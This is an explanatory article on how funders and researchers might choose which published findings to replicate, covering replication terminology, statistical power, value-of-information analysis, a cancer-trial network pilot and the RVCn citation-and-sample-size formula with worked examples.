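# Choosing which scientific findings to replicate when only a few can be checked

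## What a replication shows and why most findings never get one

Replication means testing a published result with new data. Scientists regard it as one of the main ways to tell results that hold up from those partly due to luck, error or an unusual sample, yet they seldom do it. Researchers publish far more each year than anyone could repeat, so a funder, journal or laboratory that wants to check published findings has to choose among them. A sensible choice depends on what a replication can show and what the person paying for it wants to learn.

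### The basic terms

Suppose a researcher tests whether text-message reminders help pupils learn mathematics. She recruits 200 pupils at one school, sends weekly reminders to 100 of them picked at random, and gives everyone the same test at the end of term. The pupils who got reminders score 4 points higher on average, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) is 10 points. If reminders did nothing, a gap at least that large would turn up about once in 200 such trials. She reports that reminders raise test scores. Her claim is a *finding*, meaning one empirical statement, reported in a study, that new data could support or contradict.

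A colleague who doubts the result could rerun her analysis on her data to see whether he also gets 4 points. This is a *reproduction*, and it mostly catches mistakes in code, data files and transcription. He could also run other reasonable analyses on her data, for example adjusting for last year's marks or leaving out pupils who changed class, which is a *robustness check*. Only testing the same question with new data, for example by sending reminders to other pupils at another school, is a *replication*. If the lottery happened to put the more motivated pupils in the reminder group, a reproduction would give the same 4 points and many robustness checks would come close, so it would take new pupils to expose the fluke.

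Researchers have long used terms such as "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely. The definitions here follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). In it, the centre, a US nonprofit, concedes that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data and were really replications. The centre refined the terms for SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. From 2019 to 2026, its 865 researchers reproduced, reanalysed or replicated subsets of those claims and tested whether people or machines could predict which would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New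 Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

A replication can use existing data that the original study did not use, as well as newly collected data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), which reports SCORE's replications, counts both. For example, a replication could use records from a district that already sends reminders.

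How closely the new study must copy the old one is harder to settle. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) call a study a replication if any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, with a positive result raising confidence in it and a negative one lowering it. They reject the common view that replicating means repeating the procedure, since no one can repeat an election or an earthquake and every new sample differs somehow. Suppose the colleague tries reminders on university students and finds no effect. If the original researcher would not count this against her finding because students are not schoolchildren, he has tested how far the finding extends, not replicated it. He should ask her whether such a result would count before the data come in, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome result as the wrong kind of test.

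### What a failure implies, and what a success implies

By the most common criterion, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20) in the same direction as the original. The *power* of a replication is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. If reminders truly add 4 points, a second trial with 200 pupils has a power of about 81%, so roughly one such replication in five would fail by chance. If they add only 2 points, the power drops to 29%, and the colleague would need nearly 800 pupils to bring it back to 80%.

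There is good reason to plan a replication around an effect smaller than the published one, because journals favour significant results and a small study usually reaches significance only when chance has pushed its estimate up. Among the SCORE papers that Tyner and colleagues could compare on a common scale, the median correlation was 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the replications. Their replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but at the median sample size of 545, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about 65% of the time. A failed replication of that size is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the published one, but much weaker evidence against there being any effect.

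How far a failed replication should change a reader's mind depends on the size of the study. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that reminders add 2 points or nothing. A failed replication with 200 pupils would lower the probability that reminders work from 50% to 42%, which is hardly worth the money. With 800 pupils, a failure would lower it from 50% to 17%, and a success would raise it to 97%.

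Real effects come in more than two sizes, and van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, think that treating them as if they came in only two has made people too gloomy about science. They took 16 collections of results, covering about 180,000 studies, estimated how large the true effects were relative to the noise after adjusting for publication bias, and calculated how often an exact repeat of the same size would replicate the original result. An original that had only just reached significance would replicate between 30% and 44% of the time. Even if its estimate were exactly right, a repeat would reach significance only half the time, and estimates that just clear the threshold tend to be too high. Yet in all but one of the collections, the chance that the original had at least the direction of the effect right was between 85% and 97%.

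A failed replication, particularly a small one, is poor evidence that the original was a fluke. Van Zwet and colleagues exempt studies whose design or integrity is in doubt. Their argument is also less reassuring for people who have to act on a finding than for people judging a field. A school that pays for reminders wants to know whether they add 4 points or a third of a point, which the sign of the effect doesn't show.

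A failed replication can have innocent explanations other than chance. Conditions may have changed in a way nobody thought relevant. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize in 1936 and whose experiment on frogs suggested that nerves signal to the heart by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat it, including some of Loewi's own, failed. The original had used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts are much less sensitive to the chemical. Similarly, the reminder trial could fail at a second school because that school bans phones. The replicators may also have made mistakes. Still, each further failure either casts more doubt on the claim or narrows the circumstances in which it could be true, until it may no longer matter to anyone.

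A successful replication also proves less than people often assume. Both results can be due to chance, though that is unlikely if the replication is well designed. Tyner and colleagues raise the more serious worry that the replication shares the original's flaws. If teachers knew which pupils got reminders and gave them extra attention, ten more trials run the same way would all find higher scores, and researchers would wrongly credit the text messages each time.

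Researchers also don't agree on what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with about half succeeding by the usual criterion. Any report of a *replication rate*, the share of attempted replications that succeed, therefore needs to state the criterion used.

### How few findings anyone replicates

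Replications make up 0.1% to 0.5% of published papers in economics, psychology and the health sciences, according to *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The 0.1% figure comes from *The overall incidence of published replication studies in economics is minuscule* (Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues, 2018), which covered the top 50 economics journals from 1974 to 2014. Rates in education are similar. *Facts Are More Important Than Novelty* (Makel and Plucker, 2014) found 0.13% in the field's 100 leading journals, and *Same as It Ever Was* (Cook, Therrien and colleagues, 2024) found 0.54% in special education journals between 2015 and 2022, no real improvement on earlier decades. The share is much lower in ecology and evolution, at 0.023%, or about one study in 4,300, according to *Rate and success of study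 replication in ecology and evolution* (Kelly, 2019).

These figures count only explicit replications, meaning papers that describe themselves as replications or set out to be one, and they depend on the counting method. Makel and colleagues (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched psychology papers since 1900 for the word "replication", checked a sample by hand, and estimated that about 1% were replications. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* instead examined 1,224 psychology articles without first searching a database. Nearly 20% used the word or a variant to describe one of their aims, methods they had duplicated, or an earlier finding they had re-examined. Evidently, a good deal of informal rechecking appears in papers about something else. It is hard for an outsider to find, and much of it would not pass Nosek and Errington's test, because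 a negative result would not have counted against the original.

Not all explicit replications are independent, either. Cook and colleagues found that most explicit replications in special education shared at least one author with the original study, and that these succeeded significantly more often than the rest.

Replications are also few in absolute terms. IFP cites estimates of 20 to 40 a year in the biomedical and health sciences, while grants from the US National Institutes of Health alone lead to about 130,000 papers a year. One of the larger attempts to list replications across disciplines, FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, records outcomes for 2,335 studies: 979 successes, 770 failures and 586 mixed. These figures don't give a general failure rate. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, who help run the database behind the atlas, describe it in *Did you know this study was replicated?*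 as neither comprehensive nor representative, since researchers do not pick their targets at random and often leave failed attempts unpublished.

Replications are rare mostly because of incentives. IFP notes that researchers generally get neither money nor professional credit for them. A doctoral student who can't reproduce a famous result will often assume the mistake is her own and move on without telling anyone, so the next laboratory repeats the attempt.

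Not everyone would want the share of findings that get replicated to rise very far. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, describe two attitudes to the scientific literature. People who treat it as a store of facts will want nearly everything replicated, while people who treat it as a conversation among specialists expect some of it to be wrong and would rather spend the money on new experiments. Even the first group would have to choose, because there are far more findings than the available money and researchers could check.

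### Three purposes for a replication budget

If a funder has 1,000 findings to choose from (its *candidate pool*) and money for 20 replications, it has to decide what those 20 replications should achieve.

*Targeted selection* means choosing findings because much depends on them, because they are in real doubt, or because they are cheap to check. It suits a replication program that wants to improve decisions resting on particular findings, such as whether a school district should buy a reminder service or whether a laboratory should spend three years building on a result. IFP argues that most of a replication's value lies in the chance of overturning a finding, because most researchers build on a study without waiting for a replication. A finding is therefore a strong candidate only if people use it and have reason to doubt it. Davis-Stober and colleagues give a new vaccine as an example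 that justifies heavy spending, because an error could harm a great many people. They add that someone who wants to test a theory may learn more by testing another of its predictions than by replicating the first result.

If the funder wants to estimate how reliable the whole pool is, it needs *random selection*, which gives each finding a known probability of being picked. If it draws 20 findings this way and 8 fail to replicate, the estimated failure rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. That range is wide, but it applies to all 1,000 findings. If the funder had instead picked the 20 most doubtful findings and 14 had failed, it could have inferred very little about the other 980 from that 70% failure rate. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a chapter in a handbook for replicators, similarly notes that people mostly replicate findings they doubt or find surprising,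 so the combined results seldom represent a field. With random selection, however, much of the money goes to findings that no decision depends on.

The remaining purpose is deterrence. Researchers who expect someone to check their work have a reason to take more care over all of it, including the findings that nobody ends up checking. To deter carelessness, replications have to serve as *audits*, checks whose results have consequences for the people or organisation that produced the finding. The funder therefore can't keep the names secret, as it could in a survey of reliability. It also has to include obscure findings, because researchers who produce only those would otherwise have no reason to expect a check. If 20 audits are spread at random over 1,000 findings, each finding has a 2% chance of being checked, and a group that publishes ten has about an 18% chance that at least one will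 be. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the group if the finding fails.

A funder can use one budget for more than one purpose, but splitting a small budget leaves too few replications for a precise estimate. If the funder targets 15 findings and picks only 5 at random, and 2 of those 5 fail to replicate, the estimated failure rate is again 40%, but the interval now runs from about 5% to 85%.

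AI systems make the problem worse because they can produce findings far faster than anyone can replicate them. Mathematics partly avoids this, because a small trusted program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, whoever or whatever wrote it. No program can do the same for the claim that reminders raise test scores, since its truth depends on how pupils behave. AI can help with checks that use existing data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalysed the data behind 180 published studies. They produced no usable estimate for 11. For the rest, they reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but closely matched the size of the effect in only 24%. Replicating the reminder trial requires new data, so someone still has to find another few hundred pupils and wait until the end of term.

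## Valuing a replication by the decisions it could change

A funder that wants replications to improve decisions can estimate what each one is worth before paying for it. The estimate depends on what people would do without the replication, what they would do after each possible result, and how much they stand to gain or lose. Economists call this worth the *value of information*, meaning how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if a study comes first. Health researchers have used the method for more than twenty years, and psychologists have proposed a simpler version for choosing what to replicate.

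### A worked example

Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to buy text-message reminders for every school in the country. If reminders raise test scores, the programme will gain $10 million after costs. If they don't, it will lose $8 million. The ministry thinks the finding is 60% likely to be true. Buying now has an expected gain of 0.6 × $10m − 0.4 × $8m = $2.8 million, so without more evidence the ministry should buy.

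A ministry that knew the truth would buy only if reminders worked. It would have a 60% chance of gaining $10 million and no chance of a loss, for an expected gain of $6 million. That is $3.2 million more than it can expect if it decides on current evidence, and this difference is called the *expected value of perfect information*. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that this is the most any further research could be worth.

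A real replication can give the wrong result. Suppose this one has 90% power and a 5% chance of succeeding even if reminders do nothing, and the ministry will buy only if it succeeds. There is a 54% chance that reminders work and the replication succeeds, and a 2% chance that they don't work and it succeeds anyway. The expected gain is 0.54 × $10m − 0.02 × $8m = $5.24 million, which is $2.44 million more than from buying straight away. That difference is the *expected value of sample information*, meaning the value of one particular study.

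All of that value comes from the chance that the replication fails. If it succeeds, the ministry buys, as it would have done without the replication. A failure lowers the probability that reminders work from 60% to about 14%, well below the 44% at which buying breaks even, so the ministry doesn't buy.

Now suppose the ministry starts out 95% sure. A failed replication would lower the probability only to 67%, and buying would still be the better choice. Since the ministry will buy whatever the result, the replication is worth nothing to it.

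| Probability that the finding is true | Best choice without a replication | Value of perfect information | Value of this replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Don't buy | $0.30m | $0 |
| 20% | Don't buy | $2.00m | $1.48m |
| 60% | Buy | $3.20m | $2.44m |
| 80% | Buy | $1.60m | $0.72m |
| 95% | Buy | $0.40m | $0 |

A finding that hardly anyone believes can be as poor a candidate for replication as one that nearly everyone believes. If the finding starts with a 3% probability of being true, even a successful replication would raise that only to 36%, which is not enough to make the ministry buy.

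This replication is worth nothing when the finding starts with a 95% probability of being true, but a larger one with 99% power would be worth about $0.29 million, because its failure would lower that probability to 17% and stop the purchase. Two failures in a row at 90% power would have much the same effect.

### Subtracting the cost

A study's *expected net benefit of sampling* is its value minus its cost. Jackson and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size that maximizes this. If the ministry's replication costs $1 million, its net benefit is $1.44 million. Suppose the cost is proportional to the number of pupils. Raising the power from 90% to 95% would take about 26% more pupils, adding $0.30 million in value for $0.26 million in cost, so the increase is just worth it. Raising the power to 99% would take 84% more pupils than the original plan and reduce the net benefit to $1.14 million.

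A replication is also worth less the later its result arrives. If the ministry would use reminders for ten years and buys them while it waits two years for the replication, it can act on the result for only eight of those years. With gains and losses spread evenly over the decade, the replication's value falls by a fifth, to $1.95 million. For the same reason, *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, which proposes continuing clinical trials only while further data are worth more than they cost, counts what happens to patients during the trial.

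### How health researchers use the method

Health services make many decisions like the ministry's. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, guidance from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, starts from the fact that patients lose health whenever a health service with a fixed budget funds the wrong treatment. To compare health with money, analysts put a price on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the equivalent of one year in full health. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on what to fund, uses about £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, according to Jackson and colleagues. Analysts then multiply the value per patient by the number of patients the decision will affect, which is often a guess.

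*Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (Gkekas, Parker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to deciding when to stop retesting ways of recruiting and keeping participants in clinical trials, a problem very close to choosing replications. The guidance already had five criteria, but the evidence in this area is so sparse that researchers using them would hardly ever decide to stop. The method adds a criterion that makes stopping possible. Two studies found that telephone reminders multiplied recruitment by between 1.25 and 3.02. Every value in that range favours phoning, so Gkekas and colleagues put the value of another study at zero. For redesigned information leaflets, meant to reduce dropout, the range for retention was 0.85 to 1.09. The leaflets probably reduce retention slightly, but there is about a one-in-three chance that they help, and finding out would be worth about 11 extra participants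 retained per 1,000.

Those zeros look too low. Gkekas and colleagues considered only effects inside the 95% confidence interval, so any strategy whose whole interval is favourable automatically gets a zero. They also left out the strategy's cost. They valued another study of paying participants to stay at zero too, because the interval ran from a 6% to a 36% improvement. A trial team that has to fund the payments might well want to know where in that range the effect lies.

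### What happened when a cancer network tried it

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried the method on real decisions at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials. SWOG's executive committee scores proposals and sends the best to the National Cancer Institute, which makes the final funding decision. Between February 2015 and December 2016, the team valued nine proposed randomised trials. The trials were not chosen as replications, but the same calculation applies to replications. For each trial, the team built a simple model of how patients fare, simulated the trial's possible results, and compared the health and spending that would follow with those expected if decisions relied on existing evidence. They valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at $150,000 and assumed that each trial's results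 would matter for ten years. Committee members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimates, and scored it again.

| Proposed trial | Planned patients | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown primary, phase III | 600 | $16.4bn | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder, phase III | 616 | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast, phase II | 276 | $2.4bn | 2.75 | 2.88 |
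| Pancreatic, phase II | 132 | $0.73bn | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, phase II | 60 | −$0.03bn | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, phase III | 1,000 | −$0.07bn | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric, phase II | 219 | −$1.1bn | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal, phase II | 86 | −$1.1bn | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal, phase II | 102 | −$2.1bn | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The committee did not follow the ranking. The trial with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score beforehand and tied for the worst afterwards, while a trial valued at minus $1.1 billion tied for the best. Eight of the nine scores changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. Carlson and colleagues count six of the changes as being in the direction of the estimates. This is weak evidence that members used the estimates, because seven of the eight changed scores got worse, including two of the three for trials with positive estimates.

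Members may have had good reasons. In the team's surveys, 87% of answers rated a trial's feasibility as very or extremely important, but only 13% rated current uncertainty that highly, even though a trial has no value of information without it. The estimates were also hard to trust, because SWOG's clinical experts struggled to say how uncertain they were about each treatment, and the team had to supplement their judgements with the network's record of how often its trials had met their goals.

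Information can't have negative value to someone who is free to ignore it, so the negative estimates need explaining. They arose mostly because a favourable trial would lead doctors to use very expensive drugs whose benefits, at $150,000 per QALY, were worth less than their price. Investigators complained that drug prices they did not set lowered their trials' estimated value, so the team added a version that excluded treatment costs. Others thought the method unfair to rare cancers, so the team also reported value per patient. Both requests are reasonable, but each changes the ranking, and the committee still had to decide which version mattered. At the end, 42% of the members surveyed supported adding the method to the review process, 17% opposed it, and the rest were neutral.

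British researchers had already run similar pilots. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, tested the method in the National Health Service's research programme on health technologies, and Claxton, Eggington and Ginnelly (2005), in *A pilot study of value of information analysis to support research recommendations*, tested it at NICE. Carlson and colleagues later reported that the British committees found the results interesting but did not change their decisions, partly because the method was unfamiliar and some members doubted the models. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of how trial networks and research funders set priorities, found that more than two thirds relied on interpretive methods such as consensus among interested parties, and only a small proportion relied on purely quantitative methods.

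### A shortcut for long lists of candidates

SWOG's team had nine proposals to model, each with a protocol and a known group of patients. A funder with 1,000 candidate findings can't build a model for each one, and often has no payoff values to put in the models.

Psychologists took up decision theory during an argument over whether replications were worth the money. Some had said that replication was too costly for large field studies or for studies of people who are hard to find. Coles, Tiokhin and colleagues replied in a 2018 commentary, *The Costs and Benefits of Replications*, that the dispute was about costs and benefits nobody had stated. Lakens, one of the commentary's five authors, wrote more bluntly in a blog post that year that critics who call replication "costly" without giving a figure offer nothing others can check. He argued that a high cost doesn't rule out replication, since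 physicists thought it worthwhile to build two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider so that independent teams could replicate each other's work. He wanted critics to say how likely a finding must be to be false before a direct replication is worth doing. People who think many published findings are false should favour repeating them closely, while those who trust their field's theories may learn more by testing those theories in new settings.

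Stating numbers helps people see where they disagree, though the numbers may still be wrong. If two officials at the ministry are arguing about the replication, and one thinks the finding is 70% likely to be true while the other thinks 95%, they can discuss the evidence for it instead of the cost of recruiting pupils.

Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, turned this idea into a model for choosing among candidates. They give each finding a *value*, meaning how important it would be to know for certain whether it is true, and an *uncertainty*, from 0 for complete certainty either way to 1 for no idea. The expected utility of a finding is its value times one minus its uncertainty, so an important finding that might equally well be true or false has an expected utility of zero. A replication helps by reducing the uncertainty:

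Expected utility gain = value × (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

Nobody knows the uncertainty afterwards until the replication is over. Isager and colleagues therefore use the most that a replication could achieve, which is to remove all the uncertainty:

Replication value = value × uncertainty before

This is essentially the expected value of perfect information, which can differ from the value of an actual replication, as the ministry example shows. As an illustration, Isager and colleagues use a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 when a finding is 50% likely to be true and falls in a straight line to 0 when it is certainly true or certainly false. The measure is 0.8 for a finding that is 60% likely to be true and 0.1 for one that is 95% likely. If the stakes are the same, the first finding therefore has eight times the replication value of the second, which matches the ratio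 between their values of perfect information, $3.2 million and $0.4 million. But the actual replication was worth $2.44 million in the first case and nothing in the second. Replication value ranks the two correctly but gets the ratio wrong, and Isager and colleagues warn that it can rank candidates but can't show that one is twice as worthwhile as another.

Even the ranking depends on the assumption that the amount of uncertainty a replication removes is unrelated to the finding's replication value. Poor study design can make that assumption false. Suppose one finding has a value of 100 and an uncertainty of 0.8, for a replication value of 80, and another has a value of 60 and an uncertainty of 0.5, for a replication value of 30. If people doubt the first because teachers knew which pupils got reminders, and any replication would have the same flaw, its uncertainty might fall only to 0.7,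 for a gain of 10. If a replication would reduce the second's uncertainty to 0.1, the gain would be 24, making the second the better choice. Isager and colleagues therefore recommend using a formula only to draw up a shortlist, then reading the shortlisted studies closely.

Cost can change the order again, because a funder with a fixed budget should look for the largest gain per dollar. Two cheap replications may together be worth more than an expensive one that ranks above each of them.

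Researchers who replicate already seem to think along these lines. Isager and colleagues looked at 85 replication reports, 68 of which explained the choice of target. Of those, 52 mentioned the importance of the finding and 51 its uncertainty, but only 4 mentioned low cost or feasibility, and 16 cited the replicators' own research interests. Replicators write these explanations for reviewers after the fact, so personal interest probably influenced more of the choices than the reports suggest. Rolf Zwaan and colleagues, whose defence of replication prompted the 2018 commentary, argued that interest and expertise guide original research and should guide replication too. Isager and colleagues partly agree, but point out that replicators often can't tell whether any journal will want their work, and that openly stated criteria would reduce that risk.

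### Findings with no decision attached

The ministry knew its options and what it could lose. In basic science, there is often no specific choice for a finding to inform. Nobody could have listed the decisions that would one day depend on Otto Loewi's frog heart experiments, or estimated what was at stake in them. Health economists recognise this difficulty. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* separates basic and preclinical science from research meant to inform health spending in the near term, and uses value of information for the latter.

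One reply is that scientists make decisions too. Suppose a laboratory is about to spend $600,000 on a follow-up study that will be worth $1 million if an earlier finding is true and nothing if it is false, and thinks the finding is 70% likely to be true. A replication with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate would be worth about $143,000 to that laboratory. If five laboratories face the same choice and would all act on the result, the replication is worth about $715,000. At a cost of $300,000, it would be too expensive for any one laboratory but worthwhile for a funder acting on behalf of all five. This seems the most useful reply for a funder, who can ask laboratories what they plan to do next. The estimate still leaves out uses that nobody has thought of yet, so it will usually be too low by an unknown amount.

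Jackson and colleagues offer another approach, which treats the choice of what estimate to report as the decision, so nobody has to name a payoff. The benefit of a study is then how much it reduces the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error). The original reminder trial, with 200 pupils, had a variance of about 2. Combining it with a replication of the same size would reduce this to 1, and combining it with a replication of 800 pupils would reduce it to 0.4. However, the method can't compare findings measured in different units, and if the funder rescales them to a common unit, the method will treat trivial and important findings alike.

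Isager and colleagues avoid payoffs by letting users judge value for themselves, including theoretical importance or knowledge for its own sake. Responding later to critics of RVCn, a formula that estimates replication value from citations per year and sample size, Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025) write in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* that "there is no one true definition of value". Letting users define value makes the model usable in any field but much harder to test. The ministry could eventually compare its estimates with what happened, but a field that ranks findings by theoretical importance has no such outcome to check against. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens concede that they still don't know what a severe test of a replication-value formula would look like.

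Feldman (2025), in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, thinks the approach leaves out many of the benefits of replication. He coordinates a team that has completed more than 120 replications. Replicators examine the original study in detail, and his team's work has uncovered errors that led to a published expression of concern. They also rebuild and share materials, improve measurements, and revive neglected work. He argues that because replications are so rare, almost any first replication of a published article is worthwhile. Isager and his co-authors agree that these benefits are real but reply that it is hard to identify them in advance, and that the few people willing to replicate should not spend their time on findings that matter little or are already fairly certain.

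The benefits Feldman describes are a good reason to fund more replications, but they help less in choosing between two candidates, since most replications would bring some of them. His warning about misuse is harder to dismiss, because reviewers have already cited replication value when judging replications his team had finished. By then the replicators have spent the money and only the cost of publishing remains, so a low score is a poor reason to reject the result.

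## Scoring candidates by citations, sample size and cost

A funder with a long list of candidates needs quick-to-find measures that can stand in for importance and doubt. Isager and colleagues built RVCn from two such measures, citations (C) and sample size (n). They offer it as an example of a selection rule whose assumptions anyone can check, and they don't recommend using it until researchers have tested it further.

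### The formula and its assumptions

RVCn = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1 / √n

The first part, roughly the number of citations per year, represents the finding's value. Isager and colleagues reason that researchers tend to cite papers that support decisions about their own work, such as whether to run a follow-up study, so a much-cited paper probably informs many decisions. A replication can improve only decisions that people have yet to make, so the score should reflect how often researchers will cite the paper in future. Total citations are a poor guide to this when papers differ in age. A three-year-old paper with 30 citations and a nine-year-old paper with 90 have both collected 10 a year, so there is no reason to expect the older one to collect three times as many in future. Dividing by age corrects for this if papers keep collecting citations at their past average rate. But citations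 to many papers peak and then decline, and the formula overestimates the future influence of those papers.

Adding 1 to the age prevents division by zero when a paper is less than a year old.

Citation habits differ between fields, so the full version of the formula lets users weight the citation count, for example by dividing it by the field's average. This can also remove real differences in value. In 2021, the citation database Web of Science listed nearly four times as many papers on cancer as on skin conditions. If that is because society cares more about cancer, a funder that corrects for field loses information it wanted.

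The second part, 1/√n, stands for uncertainty. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √n, so a study with four times as many participants has half the error. Because papers often don't report the standard deviation, Isager and colleagues assume it is the same for every candidate and drop it. They accept that this is never quite true, and that sample size doesn't capture other reasons for doubt, such as a badly designed experiment or a claim that goes far beyond the people studied.

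### Scoring four candidates

Suppose the funder's pool includes three published findings, A, B and C, and a fourth, D, from an AI-generated preprint posted this week.

| Candidate | Citations | Age in years | n | Citations / (age + 1) | 1/√n | RVCn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 100 | 40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| C | 900 | 19 | 900 | 45 | 0.033 | 1.5 |
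| D | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

C has the most citations per year, but it scores well below A and B because its sample is large. B comes second despite having few citations because its sample is so small.

The ranking of A and B depends on the 1 added to the age. Without it, A would score 5.0 and B 6.0, because the extra year halves B's citation rate but lowers A's by only a fifth. Isager and colleagues suggest using exact publication dates where possible, which would avoid the problem. A funder should at least treat recent papers with close scores as tied.

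Earlier replications also change the score, because n should be the combined sample size of every study that has tested the claim. If someone had already replicated A with 300 people, n would be 400 and A's score would fall to 2.0, below B's.

D scores zero because nobody has had time to cite it, and it would score zero with any sample size. To rank it, the funder would need to forecast its citations.

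### From a score to a shortlist

Isager and colleagues set out their advice to shortlist first and then read closely as four steps:

1. Collect candidates that fit the replicators' interests and expertise, leaving out any that they could not feasibly replicate.
2. Calculate RVCn for every candidate and rank them.
3. Read the highest-ranked studies closely.
4. Choose the most suitable one, or go back to the ranking and read some more.

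During the close reading, people assess how valuable and how uncertain the claim is, how far the planned replication could reduce that uncertainty, and what the replication would cost. The score therefore only has to be good enough for choosing which papers to read first. A more accurate formula might not be worth the trouble of collecting the data for it.

### Adding cost

Cost is considered only at the third step, as a matter of judgement. A funder might instead divide each score by the cost of the replication. Suppose A would cost $150,000, B $20,000 and C $75,000.

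| Candidate | RVCn | Cost | RVCn per $10,000 | Square root of RVCn per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | $150,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| B | 3.0 | $20,000 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| C | 1.5 | $75,000 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

B is now far ahead, and A has dropped to second. Replicating both B and C would cost $55,000 less than replicating A alone.

However, like replication value in general, RVCn can only rank candidates, so the scores don't show that replicating A is worth 4.0/1.5, or about 2.7, times as much as replicating C. The square roots of the scores would give the same original ranking, so they would work just as well for that purpose. Yet C beats A in the table's last column, so the choice between them depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

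B's lead is much safer. A costs 7.5 times as much as B, so it is the better buy only if replicating it is worth more than 7.5 times as much as replicating B. A is a better buy than C only if replicating it is worth more than twice as much as replicating C. Reviewers who have read the papers can discuss whether A is worth that much more, which seems a better use of the costs than dividing the scores by them.

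### Other selection rules

Several earlier rules use only one side of the calculation. Makel and colleagues (2012) thought it would be strange for a paper to reach 100 citations without a published replication attempt. Feldman welcomes that they named a threshold but finds the number arbitrary. Under a 100-citation rule, A and C would qualify and B would not, however doubtful B was. Matiasz and colleagues (2018) based a rule on how many replications a finding already has. Because so few findings have any, most candidates in a typical pool would tie.

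Field, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2019) argue in *When and Why to Replicate* that replicating results at random is neither efficient nor useful. They first measure the strength of the statistical evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can distinguish good evidence of no effect from little evidence either way. A value near 1 means that the study hardly favours either possibility, so the finding is a good candidate for replication. Field and colleagues then judge these ambiguous findings on qualities such as theoretical importance and method.

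The two methods can disagree sharply. Isager and colleagues give the example of a 2015 study of transgender children that had 303 citations and only 16 and 17 observations per condition. It is a strong candidate by RVCn, but its Bayes factor is 126, so there is little doubt that some effect exists. Another 2015 study, on whether fresh starts spur people to pursue their goals, had 123 citations and 213 participants. It ranks fairly low on RVCn, but its Bayes factor is 0.97, which means the evidence barely favors either hypothesis. The open question is how large the effect is in the first study and whether there is one at all in the second. A school paying for reminders would care more about the size of an effect, while someone testing a theory that predicts the effect would care more about whether it exists.

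Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, compared the methods on two sets of published results and found almost no correlation between the methods (−0.09 and −0.12). In the set from the 2019 work, the eight results that Field and colleagues had recommended for replication had a median RVCn of 0.42, compared with 0.88 for the other 49. In the other set, from clinical psychology, the medians were equal. A funder's choice of formula can therefore largely determine its shortlist. The comparison doesn't show that either method is wrong, because the recommended results had first passed a Bayes-factor screen that ignores citations, so there was no strong reason to expect them to have high RVCn scores.

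### Testing the score against researchers' choices

Nobody can observe the true value of a replication, so Isager and colleagues tested RVCn against the studies researchers had chosen to replicate. If researchers tend to choose worthwhile targets and the formula works, replicated studies should score higher than others. The team compared 167 replicated studies, mostly in psychology, from the Curate Science database with 4,071 studies listed in meta-analyses in the journal *Psychological Bulletin*, assuming that few of the latter had been replicated.

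| Median | Replicated studies | Comparison studies |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 9.25 | 2.67 |
| Sample size | 57 | 113 |
| RVCn | 1.01 | 0.22 |

A randomly chosen replicated study would outscore a randomly chosen comparison study about 80% of the time. Both parts of the formula contributed to this difference, since the replicated studies had more citations and smaller samples.

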